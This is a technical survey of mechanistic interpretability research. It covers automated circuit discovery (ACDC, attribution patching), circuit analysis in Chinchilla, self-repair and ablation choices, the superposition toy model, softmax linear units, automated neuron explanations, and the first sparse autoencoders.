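Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, described the workflow behind several such studies. The researcher chooses a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicit it, and a metric, decides how finely to divide the model, and then patches repeatedly to remove the parts that don't matter to the behaviour. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the patching. It treats the model as a graph of heads and MLP layers joined by edges. Starting at the output and working backwards, it replaces the activation passing along one edge at a time with its value from a corrupted prompt, and checks how far the model's predictions move, measured by KL divergence. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, the algorithm permanently deletes the edge.

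One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the edges ACDC kept included all five kinds of component in their circuit. On the indirect-object task, however, ACDC missed the negative name movers unless the threshold was very small, because it tends to keep parts that help with the task. Its results also varied with the threshold, the metric and the corrupted prompts. Researchers still had to work out what the remaining parts do.

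ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge. Nanda's attribution patching avoids this by replacing the experiment with a linear estimate:

$$\text{effect of patching } a \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{logit difference}}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\text{corrupted}}$$

A single backward pass computes this gradient for every activation at once, so two forward passes and one backward pass cover every possible patch. For GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens, Nanda estimated a speed-up of about 30,000 times over patching every head at every position. The method gives decent estimates for small changes, such as one head's output, and poor estimates for large ones, such as a whole residual stream, so he recommended using it to suggest hypotheses that slower methods can test.

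Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the formula to edges and recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. This was surprising because, on the task where they compared the estimates with real patching, the two agreed only weakly ($R^2 = 0.27$) and the estimates were about twice as large as the measured effects. The estimates were evidently good enough to rank edges, at least when judged against hand-found circuits that contained errors of their own. Patching every component can take too much compute on the largest models, so Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, propose using the estimate as a filter before real patching. They also corrected two kinds of failure that made it overlook important components. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe another refinement, which integrates the gradients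 to make the resulting circuits more faithful.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these methods work on a model hundreds of times larger, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 heads each. The task was to answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, by giving a letter. The 70-billion-parameter version gets 68 per cent right, while the 7-billion version gets 26 per cent, which is close to guessing. The paper studies only how Chinchilla turns the right answer into a letter, not how it identifies that answer.

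The standard methods still worked at this size. The team found 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers) that account for 80 per cent of the total positive direct effect on the correct letter. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance. The most interesting were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right option and copy it. Earlier heads carry information from the text of the right answer to the final token, where the correct letter heads use it to choose the letter.

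The team found it much harder to determine what information the correct letter heads use. They could compress the heads' queries and keys into three dimensions with no loss of performance, and guessed that these dimensions encode something like "Nth item in a list". If so, the heads should work equally well with other labels. When the team replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads evidently use both a general sense of position in a list and something specific to the usual letters. The team also had no satisfying explanation for why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and did not identify most of the earlier part of the circuit.

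### Narrow prompts and heads with several jobs

Lieberum and colleagues called the work very labour-intensive, and each project of this kind explained one behaviour on one type of prompt. An explanation that fits a narrow set of prompts can also be misleading about the parts involved. Wang and colleagues had speculated that the negative name movers help the model hedge its predictions. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied one of these heads, 10.7, on ordinary web text and found a more general role. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses a second "love", which leaves more probability for "war". This mechanism accounts for 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on web text. On the indirect-object task, the right answer is a name already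 in the prompt, so the same mechanism lowers its score.

Induction heads showed a similar problem, because in the indirect-object circuit they send a position signal instead of predicting the next word. Circuits found automatically may not carry over well to other prompts either. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on two-person sentences had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. Because the first score is already close to zero, the comparison is weak evidence.

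The explanation of even the best-understood circuit looked less complete once researchers measured it. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended path patching to any set of paths, so that a researcher can state an explanation exactly and score it. They tested the three-step account of induction heads in a two-layer model on web text. The account scored 28.2 per cent, on a scale where 0 per cent is no better than assuming that the induction heads do nothing. Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised the score to 48.6 per cent.

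### Backup heads and the choice of ablation

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they knocked out all three name movers at once. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads had taken over. If a model compensates like this, removing a part with little damage doesn't show that the part was unimportant.

They suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same compensation in models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the full explanation. Copy suppression explains part of the compensation. Without the name movers, the negative heads have less to suppress, and McDougall and colleagues attributed 39 per cent of the compensation on the indirect-object task to this. Rushing and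 Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation for single heads across several families of models on ordinary text. It was usually partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. Perhaps 30 per cent of it came from layer normalisation, a rescaling step that researchers often ignore. Removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream, and the rescaling then amplifies what is left. Researchers still dispute whether these effects should be called "self-repair". *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) re-tests the indirect-object circuit by swapping name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in graded amounts, from a quarter of a full swap to four times a full swap.

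The faithfulness score of 87 per cent also depended on choices that had seemed minor, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found when they re-tested the indirect-object circuit in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, which fits the description better, the median score rose well above 100 per cent. Replacing ablated activations with those from a single other prompt, instead of an average, lowered the score, and so did ablating at every token position. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

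Some of these choices change what an experiment measures. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything it does, including any part in recognising that a name should come next, whereas replacing the output with its average over similar sentences leaves that part intact. Miller and colleagues showed this effect in tiny transformers compiled from known programs. ACDC and two other algorithms had seemed to miss parts of the true circuit, but the supposed true circuit assumed zeroed activations, while the algorithms used activations from other prompts. When the methods matched, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly. Published circuits are also hard to compare, because no two of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues examined used exactly the same method. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) likewise found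 little consensus on how to patch.

Even with better ablations, the smallest parts of these circuits would still have been whole attention heads and whole MLP layers. In Chinchilla, most of the 13 MLP layers contributed strongly to only one or two of the four answer letters, and treating each layer as one block hid which neurons were responsible. Lieberum and colleagues suggested that the right unit might be a group of neurons, because there was already some evidence that networks store features in superposition. From 2024, some researchers built circuits out of sparse features instead.

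## Superposition and the trouble with single neurons, 2022 to 2023

Researchers could easily split an MLP layer into smaller parts if each of its neurons had one meaning. But many neurons in InceptionV1 are polysemantic, and language models seemed to have far more of them. In 2022 Anthropic's interpretability team proposed two hypotheses that together would explain why neurons are polysemantic.

### Two hypotheses about how networks store features

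The linear representation hypothesis, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) state it in *Toy Models of Superposition*, has two parts. A layer's activations break down into features that can be understood separately, and each feature has its own direction. If $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the strengths of the features on some input, the layer's activation vector is

$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The strengths themselves may depend on the input in complicated ways. Only the step from strengths to activations has to be linear.

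The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen". Researchers had found similar arithmetic in networks that generate images. Neurons with one clear meaning, such as the curve detectors, also fit the hypothesis, because a neuron is a direction. The theoretical argument is that a neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so it can read a feature stored along a direction in a single step, while features stored in other ways would usually take more layers to decode. None of this shows that every feature is linear. Elhage and colleagues built an artificial example of a non-linear code, though they guessed that such codes would be inefficient for real networks. They also struggled to define a feature, and settled loosely on a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would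 reliably devote a neuron. They conceded that this definition is slightly circular.

The superposition hypothesis adds that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are nearly perpendicular. Linear representation could hold without superposition, since a layer of 500 neurons might store 500 features along 500 perpendicular directions. Two mathematical results suggest that superposition is possible. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. In compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, it is often possible to recover a long vector from a much shorter one if most of the long vector's entries are zero.

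The evidence from real networks was weaker. Superposition should produce polysemantic neurons, but so would a layer that stored 500 features along 500 perpendicular directions that didn't line up with its neurons. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence for superposition in particular, and in 2026 critics argued that the field had misread the evidence for it.

### The toy model

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so nobody can count them and compare the total with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues got round this by making up the features themselves. Their input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, each the strength of one invented feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The model squeezes the list into a shorter vector $h = Wx$ of $m$ numbers and then tries to rebuild the original:

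$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero, and $b$ is a constant for each feature, called the bias. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ costs. Importance stands in for the fact that, to a classifier of dog breeds, say, a floppy ear matters more than most other things in a picture.

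The matrix $W^\top W$ holds the overlap between every pair of feature directions. Without the ReLU, and with a slightly different input distribution, the loss depends on these overlaps in a simple way:

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

The first sum falls as the model represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap, an overlap that Elhage and colleagues call interference. In this linear case, the model never benefits from storing more than $m$ features, so it keeps the $m$ most important ones along perpendicular directions and drops the rest.

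With the ReLU, the result depends on how rare the features are. Elhage and colleagues trained models with 20 features and 5 dimensions, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the model kept the top five, as a linear model would. As the features became rarer, it began to store some of the less important ones in pairs pointing in opposite directions. When they were very rare, every feature shared space with others.

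A model with two features to represent and only one dimension can drop one feature, or it can store both in opposite directions and lose the ability to represent them together. As Elhage and colleagues varied the features' rarity and relative importance, the trained models jumped from one solution to another instead of blending them.

### Five features in two dimensions

A model trained on five equally important features, each active 5 per cent of the time, shows what the ReLU and the bias do. It spaces the features' directions evenly in the plane, like the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others are 144 degrees apart. For directions of length 1, the overlap between two features is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest.

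Suppose that only feature 1 is active, with strength 1. The model should return 1 for that feature and 0 for the other four.

| Feature | Angle from feature 1 | Overlap | After ReLU, no bias | Longer directions, bias of −0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 and 5 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |

Without the ReLU, the model would return the overlaps unchanged, and the pentagon's squared error would be 1.5. Keeping two features on perpendicular axes and ignoring the other three would give a lower average error, 0.6. The ReLU sets both overlaps of −0.81 to zero, which cuts the pentagon's error to 0.19 and makes storing all five features better than storing two.

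A negative bias can remove the remaining errors of 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from every output would also reduce the correct answer to 0.69, so the directions have to be longer to compensate. If each has a squared length of 1.45 and the bias is −0.45, the output is exactly 1 for feature 1 and exactly 0 for its neighbours.

This repair is exact only when the active feature has strength 1. If feature 1 has strength 0.5, it comes back as 0.28, and any strength below about 0.31 comes back as 0. That is presumably why the trained model uses only a slight negative bias and tolerates some interference. The errors are worse when two features are active. If features 1 and 3 are both at full strength, the settings in the last column return 0 for each of them and 0.45 for feature 2, which is absent. When each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, two or more are active together on only about 2 per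 cent of inputs, compared with 81 per cent when each is active half of the time. In a similar experiment with features of unequal importance, the model stored two of the five when all were always active, four when each was active 20 per cent of the time, and all five at 10 per cent.

The same reasoning limits superposition in larger spaces. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but a layer that stores more features also has more of them active at once. Elhage and colleagues used a bound from compressed sensing to estimate that, if features are active at a fixed rate, their number can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. A layer can store more features per dimension when each is active less often.

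### What the toy model leaves open

The experiments are easy to reproduce, and researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each replicated some of them before publication. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found the same all-or-nothing pattern with 1,000 features, whose directions had lengths near 0 or 1. It also showed that weight decay changes the degree of superposition.

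But replications of a toy model give little evidence about language models. The toy model shows that a network will use superposition if the data contain many features that are rare but useful to store. Elhage and colleagues built such features into their data and, in most experiments, made them independent of one another, which real features surely aren't. Many of their larger models arranged features in triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes, which the team thought looked "too elegant to be true" and might be peculiar to the toy setting. They had no statistical test for superposition in a real network and did not know whether superposition would disappear in a large enough one.

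The theory had some indirect support. In a variant of the toy model that had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons, each neuron handled one feature when the features were common. As features became rarer, neurons took on several, and at intermediate levels the same model contained both kinds. Some neurons responded strongly to one main feature and weakly to others, a pattern researchers had also seen in language models. The theory also predicts more polysemantic neurons where features are rarer, which fits InceptionV1, whose later layers detect more specific things and have more of these neurons. The team already knew about these patterns in real networks, so the matches are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The variant also shows that a network can compute with features in superposition as well as store them, at least for a function as simple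 as the absolute value.

Interference may also affect the weights between features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call this a central issue for describing a model's circuits in general rather than one prompt at a time.

### Changing the neurons: softmax linear units

If superposition makes neurons hard to read, one remedy is to train models that use less of it. Three months before the toy model appeared, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried this by replacing the function that acts on each MLP layer's neurons with

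$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

This function makes strong activations suppress weak ones. The list (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A single strong neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, but activity spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training should therefore favour giving a feature its own neuron.

On its own, the change made models perform like standard models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding layer normalisation after the new function restored performance. In models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters, the remaining difference was equivalent to a change in model size of no more than 5 per cent.

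To see whether the neurons were easier to read, team members looked at about 20 passages on which each neuron fired strongly and spent a minute or two deciding whether one rule explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest firings. They rated 60 neurons from each model without knowing which kind of model the neurons came from. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of readable neurons rose from about 35 to about 60 per cent. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33 to 42 per cent, and the team did not know why. The neurons they could now read included three that respond to the word "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and another that responds to numbers only when they count people.

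Layer normalisation complicates this result. It rescales a layer's output, so a pattern that SoLU has shrunk for being spread over many neurons can regain its size. One member of the team sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", and found that far more of the weak activations were unrelated to those words after the normalisation than before it. He knew which examples were which, so the comparison may be biased, but it suggests that the model was still storing other features where the raters had not looked. The team called the recovery in performance the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for superposition. They later added a note that they had lost confidence in the rating method, because a neuron with one meaning when it fires strongly may have several when it fires weakly.

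### Explaining every neuron with GPT-4

Reading neurons by hand was also slow. In May 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the task at OpenAI and applied it to all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the procedure:

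1. Run 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL, pick the five that activate the neuron most strongly, and have GPT-4 write a short explanation of what they have in common.
2. Give GPT-4 the explanation and some other text, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token.
3. Score the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Few neurons scored well. The average score was 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), and a correlation of that size accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activations. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but that most of these were not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models.

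The low scores might be partly due to GPT-4 rather than the neurons, since human explanations scored higher than GPT-4's. Lee and colleagues tried simpler prompts, which helped a weaker model, GPT-3.5, but made no significant difference for GPT-4. On randomly chosen neurons, all of their prompt versions scored between 0.09 and 0.13.

Even the highest-scoring explanations did poorly under a stricter test. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6 per cent of the total, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested a sample of 300 of them in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They wrote sentences containing words that fitted each explanation, and searched a large body of text for other words that activated the neuron. Only 64 per cent of the fitting words activated the neuron, and only half of the words that activated it fitted the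 explanation. One neuron, which was said to respond to days of the week, activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

Such errors got through because the scoring method used ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. If an explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron responds only to 2000, a random excerpt will hardly ever mention 2001, so the mistake rarely lowers the score. Huang and colleagues also replaced a neuron's activation with its value on another input, for example on prompts that ask for the year after a given one, and found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their explanations implied.

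In the OpenAI project, Bills and colleagues also started with random directions in layer 10, had GPT-4 explain each one, adjusted the direction to raise its score, and repeated the process. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report that these directions reached an average score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison is biased towards the directions, because the procedure optimised them for that score. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that the readable units in a language model are directions that span many neurons.

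### Three ways out

*Toy Models of Superposition* lists three ways to deal with superposition:

- Build models without it. In the toy model this is easy, because a penalty on the size of the activations removes superposition at the price of a higher loss. In a language model, the price could be large, since many useful features are very rare and superposition lets the model fit in far more of them. Elhage and colleagues saw some hope in mixture-of-experts models, which run only a fraction of their neurons on each token and can therefore afford many more.
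- Train the model as usual and find the feature directions afterwards. This leaves performance alone, but nobody knows in advance how many directions to look for. For a large model, the search might involve activations from millions of neurons on billions of tokens, and a thousand or more times as many features as neurons.
- Combine the two, by changing the model enough to reduce superposition and then looking for the directions that remain.

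In June 2022, Anthropic's team expected that avoiding superposition during training would be easier than untangling it later. By May 2023, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) included a note on "Attacking Superposition with Dictionary Learning", a method for finding feature directions after training. Anthropic and others chose sparse autoencoders for this.

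## The first sparse autoencoders, 2022 to 2023

Sparse autoencoders come from sparse coding, also called dictionary learning, which learns a set of building blocks and represents each data point as a combination of only a few of them. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied it to photographs of natural scenes and got building blocks that resembled the edges that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. Machine-learning researchers later tried similar methods on word embeddings, and in 2021 one group applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a 12-layer transformer, though with fewer features than dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* gave researchers a reason to look for more features than dimensions.

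### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to output a copy of its input. A sparse autoencoder must build the copy from a few active features out of a large dictionary. It has a single hidden layer with one unit for each feature. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this version:

1. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ from the language model and computes a strength for every feature: $f = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)$. Each row of $W_e$ gives one feature's score. The biases in $b_e$ shift the scores, and ReLU switches off every feature whose score is negative.
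2. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results: $\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$. The columns of $W_d$ are the feature directions, and together they form the dictionary.
3. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$, averaged over many activations.

The first part of the loss, the reconstruction loss, measures how far the copy is from the original. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the strengths of all the features. The researcher chooses $\lambda$, which sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. The language model stays fixed during training, and the data needs no labels.

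A small example shows why the penalty favours few active features. Suppose the activation is (1.2, 1.6) and the dictionary has four directions of length 1: $a$ = (1, 0), $b$ = (0, 1), $c$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $d$ = (0.8, −0.6). Suppose also that there is no $b_d$, each encoder row is five times the matching direction, and every encoder bias is −8. The four scores are 6, 8, 10 and 0 before the bias and −2, 0, 2 and −8 after it. ReLU leaves only $c$ active, with a strength of 2, and the decoder returns 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which is the original activation.

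Many other combinations of the same four directions also rebuild it exactly:

| Solution | Strengths of $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$ | Reconstruction loss | Sum of strengths | Total loss, $\lambda$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One active feature | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| Two active features | 1.2, 1.6, 0, 0 | 0 | 2.8 | 0.28 |
| Four active features | 0.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.30 |

These solutions have the same reconstruction loss but different penalties. If each active feature is one leg of a walk from zero to the activation, the penalty is proportional to the length of the walk, so it is lowest for a single straight leg. A penalty on the squares of the strengths would instead favour the solution with four active features, because the squares sum to 4, 4 and 3. Counting the active features would be the most direct measure of sparsity, but the count doesn't change when a strength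 changes slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training.

The directions must also keep a fixed length. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would cut the penalty in half without making it any sparser.

### A test with known answers

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim research report from the AI safety company Conjecture. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space to serve as features, and made each artificial activation from about five of them. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They suspected that an autoencoder might rebuild the data well using directions other than the ones that had generated it.

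The sparse autoencoder found almost all of the true directions. The team matched each true direction with the closest learned one and averaged their cosine similarities. This average stayed high over nearly a tenfold range of sparsity penalties, and for dictionaries from one to eight times the true size. Other researchers, including Trenton Bricken at Anthropic, reproduced the result, according to *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*.

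The results were much less clear on a real language model with six layers and 31 million parameters. The Conjecture team had identified indirect signs that a dictionary is large enough, such as the appearance of dead features, but even the largest dictionaries for the language model had no dead features. Taken at face value, this suggested that the model had more than 100,000 features in a residual stream of 256 dimensions. The team called the evidence very weak, and Sharkey later regretted publishing the number and suspected that the autoencoders had needed more training.

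### Anthropic's one-layer model

In 2022, Anthropic's team had favoured training models that avoid superposition. But when they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons were still polysemantic.

Bricken and colleagues use a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, to explain why training a language model favors a neuron with two meanings. The text contains one of four features, each equally common and each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model predicts that token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two of the features, the model always has to guess between two tokens, but its loss is only ln 2, or about 0.69. Training an autoencoder on squared error doesn't necessarily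 favor neurons with two meanings.

They also tried more powerful dictionary learning methods, but preferred the sparse autoencoder because it can handle billions of examples. They worried, too, that a stronger method might recover features that the language model itself can't read. A sparse autoencoder has about the same structure as an MLP layer, so it shouldn't be much more capable than one.

"Towards Monosemanticity" applied sparse autoencoders to a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens. With only one layer, a feature's effect on the logits is nearly linear and easy to calculate. The researchers trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from the MLP layer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. In that dictionary, 168 features never activated across 100 million tokens, and another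 292 activated less than once per million tokens. The researchers excluded both groups from their analysis.

### The Arabic-script feature

One feature in this dictionary responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25 per cent when the feature is barely active to 98 per cent when its activation is above 5. Weak activations are therefore much less specific than strong ones, as they were for the curve detectors in InceptionV1.

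The feature also misses some Arabic text. In the random examples, it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and a different Arabic-script feature fired on exactly those tokens. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and a simple score for Arabic script was 0.74.

Bricken and colleagues then tested how the feature affects the output. When active, it raises the logits of tokens that make up Arabic characters, and setting it to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. They also prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its maximum while the model continued the text. The continuation matched their interpretation of the feature. These tests are stronger evidence than the examples that activate the feature, because the autoencoder has no access to any part of the model after the MLP layer.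 If a feature were only a pattern in the text, there would be no reason for its effects on the output to match that interpretation.

No single neuron matches the Arabic script feature. Only one neuron had any Arabic script among the 20 examples that activated it most, and only in one of them. The neuron whose activity was closest to the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The feature's direction has weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative.

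The team also trained a second transformer from different random starting weights, and one of its features had an activity correlation of 0.91 with a feature in the first model. Over the whole dictionary, the median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This supports universality only modestly, because the two models had the same architecture and training data.

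### Ratings, and how much the features explain

The researchers chose the Arabic feature because it was easy to test. To judge typical features, Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. Earlier ratings at Anthropic had concentrated on the strongest activations, so he used examples from the whole range. He scored 412 ranges of activation from 162 features and neurons on a scale that went up to 14, based on how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activations and the effects on the next token. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which means that he typically couldn't even guess what a neuron represented. These scores come from a single rater who was also on the team.

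To assess larger numbers of features and neurons, the team adapted OpenAI's automated explanation method, using Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4. Claude predicted the activations of features better than those of neurons. The team also added a test based on output, in which Claude used only the explanation to judge whether a feature or neuron made a given token more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

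To measure how much of the MLP layer's contribution the dictionary captures, Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. This raised the loss by 21 per cent as much as deleting the layer would have, so they reported that the features recover 79 per cent of its contribution. A dictionary of 131,072 features with a weaker sparsity penalty recovered 94.5 per cent. They regarded these figures as overestimates, because a model without its only MLP layer is an especially bad baseline. A small MLP layer trained from scratch could reach similar percentages. The figures also cover all features, interpretable or not.

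A control experiment raised a further problem with automated scores. The team randomly shuffled the transformer's weights and trained an autoencoder on the result. Many of its features responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. Yet the median automated score for predicting activations was higher for the shuffled model than for the real one, because single-token features are very easy to explain. The real model did better on the remaining features and on the test based on output, where the shuffled model scored at chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reported broadly similar quality scores for random and trained transformers across model sizes and layers. A high automated score alone is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary describes something the model has learned.

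### Feature splitting

The 512-feature dictionary has one feature for base64, a way of writing any data as a string of letters, digits and two symbols. The 4,096-feature dictionary has three, and the 16,384-feature dictionary has many more. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

Each of the three base64 features has its own role, although they first looked like a fault in the method. One fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The distinction helps the model because its tokeniser merges neighbouring digits into one token, so the token after a lone digit is unlikely to be another digit. The third, which none of the researchers had thought to look for, responds to base64 strings that encode ordinary text.

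Features for common words split in the same way. In the smallest dictionary, a single feature responds to "the" in mathematical writing and raises the scores of words such as "denominator" and "remainder". The dictionary with 16,384 features has one version for machine learning, which favours "dataset" and "classifier", and another for abstract algebra, which favours "quotient" and "subgroup". One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the". Features in a larger dictionary can also combine parts of several features from a smaller one, so the splits don't form a tree.

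These splits might reflect how the model works. If the model stored "the" and "physics" separately, it could only add the words that tend to follow "the" to the words that are common in physics. A joint feature allows a sharper prediction, so the team thought the splits were at least partly real.

The L1 penalty could also produce such features by itself. Suppose that, in the two-dimensional example, $a$ stands for "the", $b$ stands for "physics", and the model has added 1.2 of $a$ to 1.6 of $b$. The correct answer, which uses $a$ and $b$ separately, has a penalty of 0.28. The combined direction $c$, "the in physics", rebuilds the same activation with a penalty of 0.20, so training favours it even though the model stores two separate features. Sharkey later commented on the Conjecture report that the features are probably too fine-grained, because the method finds directions that can be separated,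 and the network may not use those directions.

If features keep splitting, there may be no correct dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because a small dictionary could summarize a large model. But without a correct size, it is hard to say what a complete list of features would be.

### The Pythia models

About three weeks before Anthropic's paper, a team supervised by Sharkey published similar findings for ordinary language models with several layers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. They trained their autoencoders on the residual stream instead of the MLP layer, using at most 50 million activation vectors, and each run took less than an hour on one graphics processor. A member of the team wrote in *Comparing Anthropic's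 Dictionary Learning to Ours* that both groups were pleasantly surprised to find the other doing similar work.

Single residual-stream dimensions are a weak baseline, so Cunningham and colleagues also compared their features with random directions and with directions found by two standard methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The sparse features had much higher automated explanation scores in the early layers of Pythia-70M. By layer 4, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the final layer their advantage nearly disappeared. Many individual features also had low scores. The first five in the layer 1 dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

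Their most distinctive evidence came from the indirect-object task. They ran Pythia-410M on a sentence whose answer was "Bob" and on a copy in which "Vanessa" replaced "Bob". They then changed selected features in the "Bob" run to the strengths they had in the "Vanessa" run and measured how close the predictions came to those for "Vanessa". Getting equally close took fewer sparse features than principal components, and a smaller total edit. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did no better than principal components, so the advantage came from sparsity. The most heavily penalised dictionaries could never get as close, because they left out part of the activation.

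They also traced one feature, which predicts a closing bracket in the last layer of Pythia-70M, back through the network. They removed features from earlier layers one at a time to see which ones drive it, and found that several detect text that comes before a closing bracket, such as dates and acronyms. Bricken and colleagues could not have done this because their model had only one layer.

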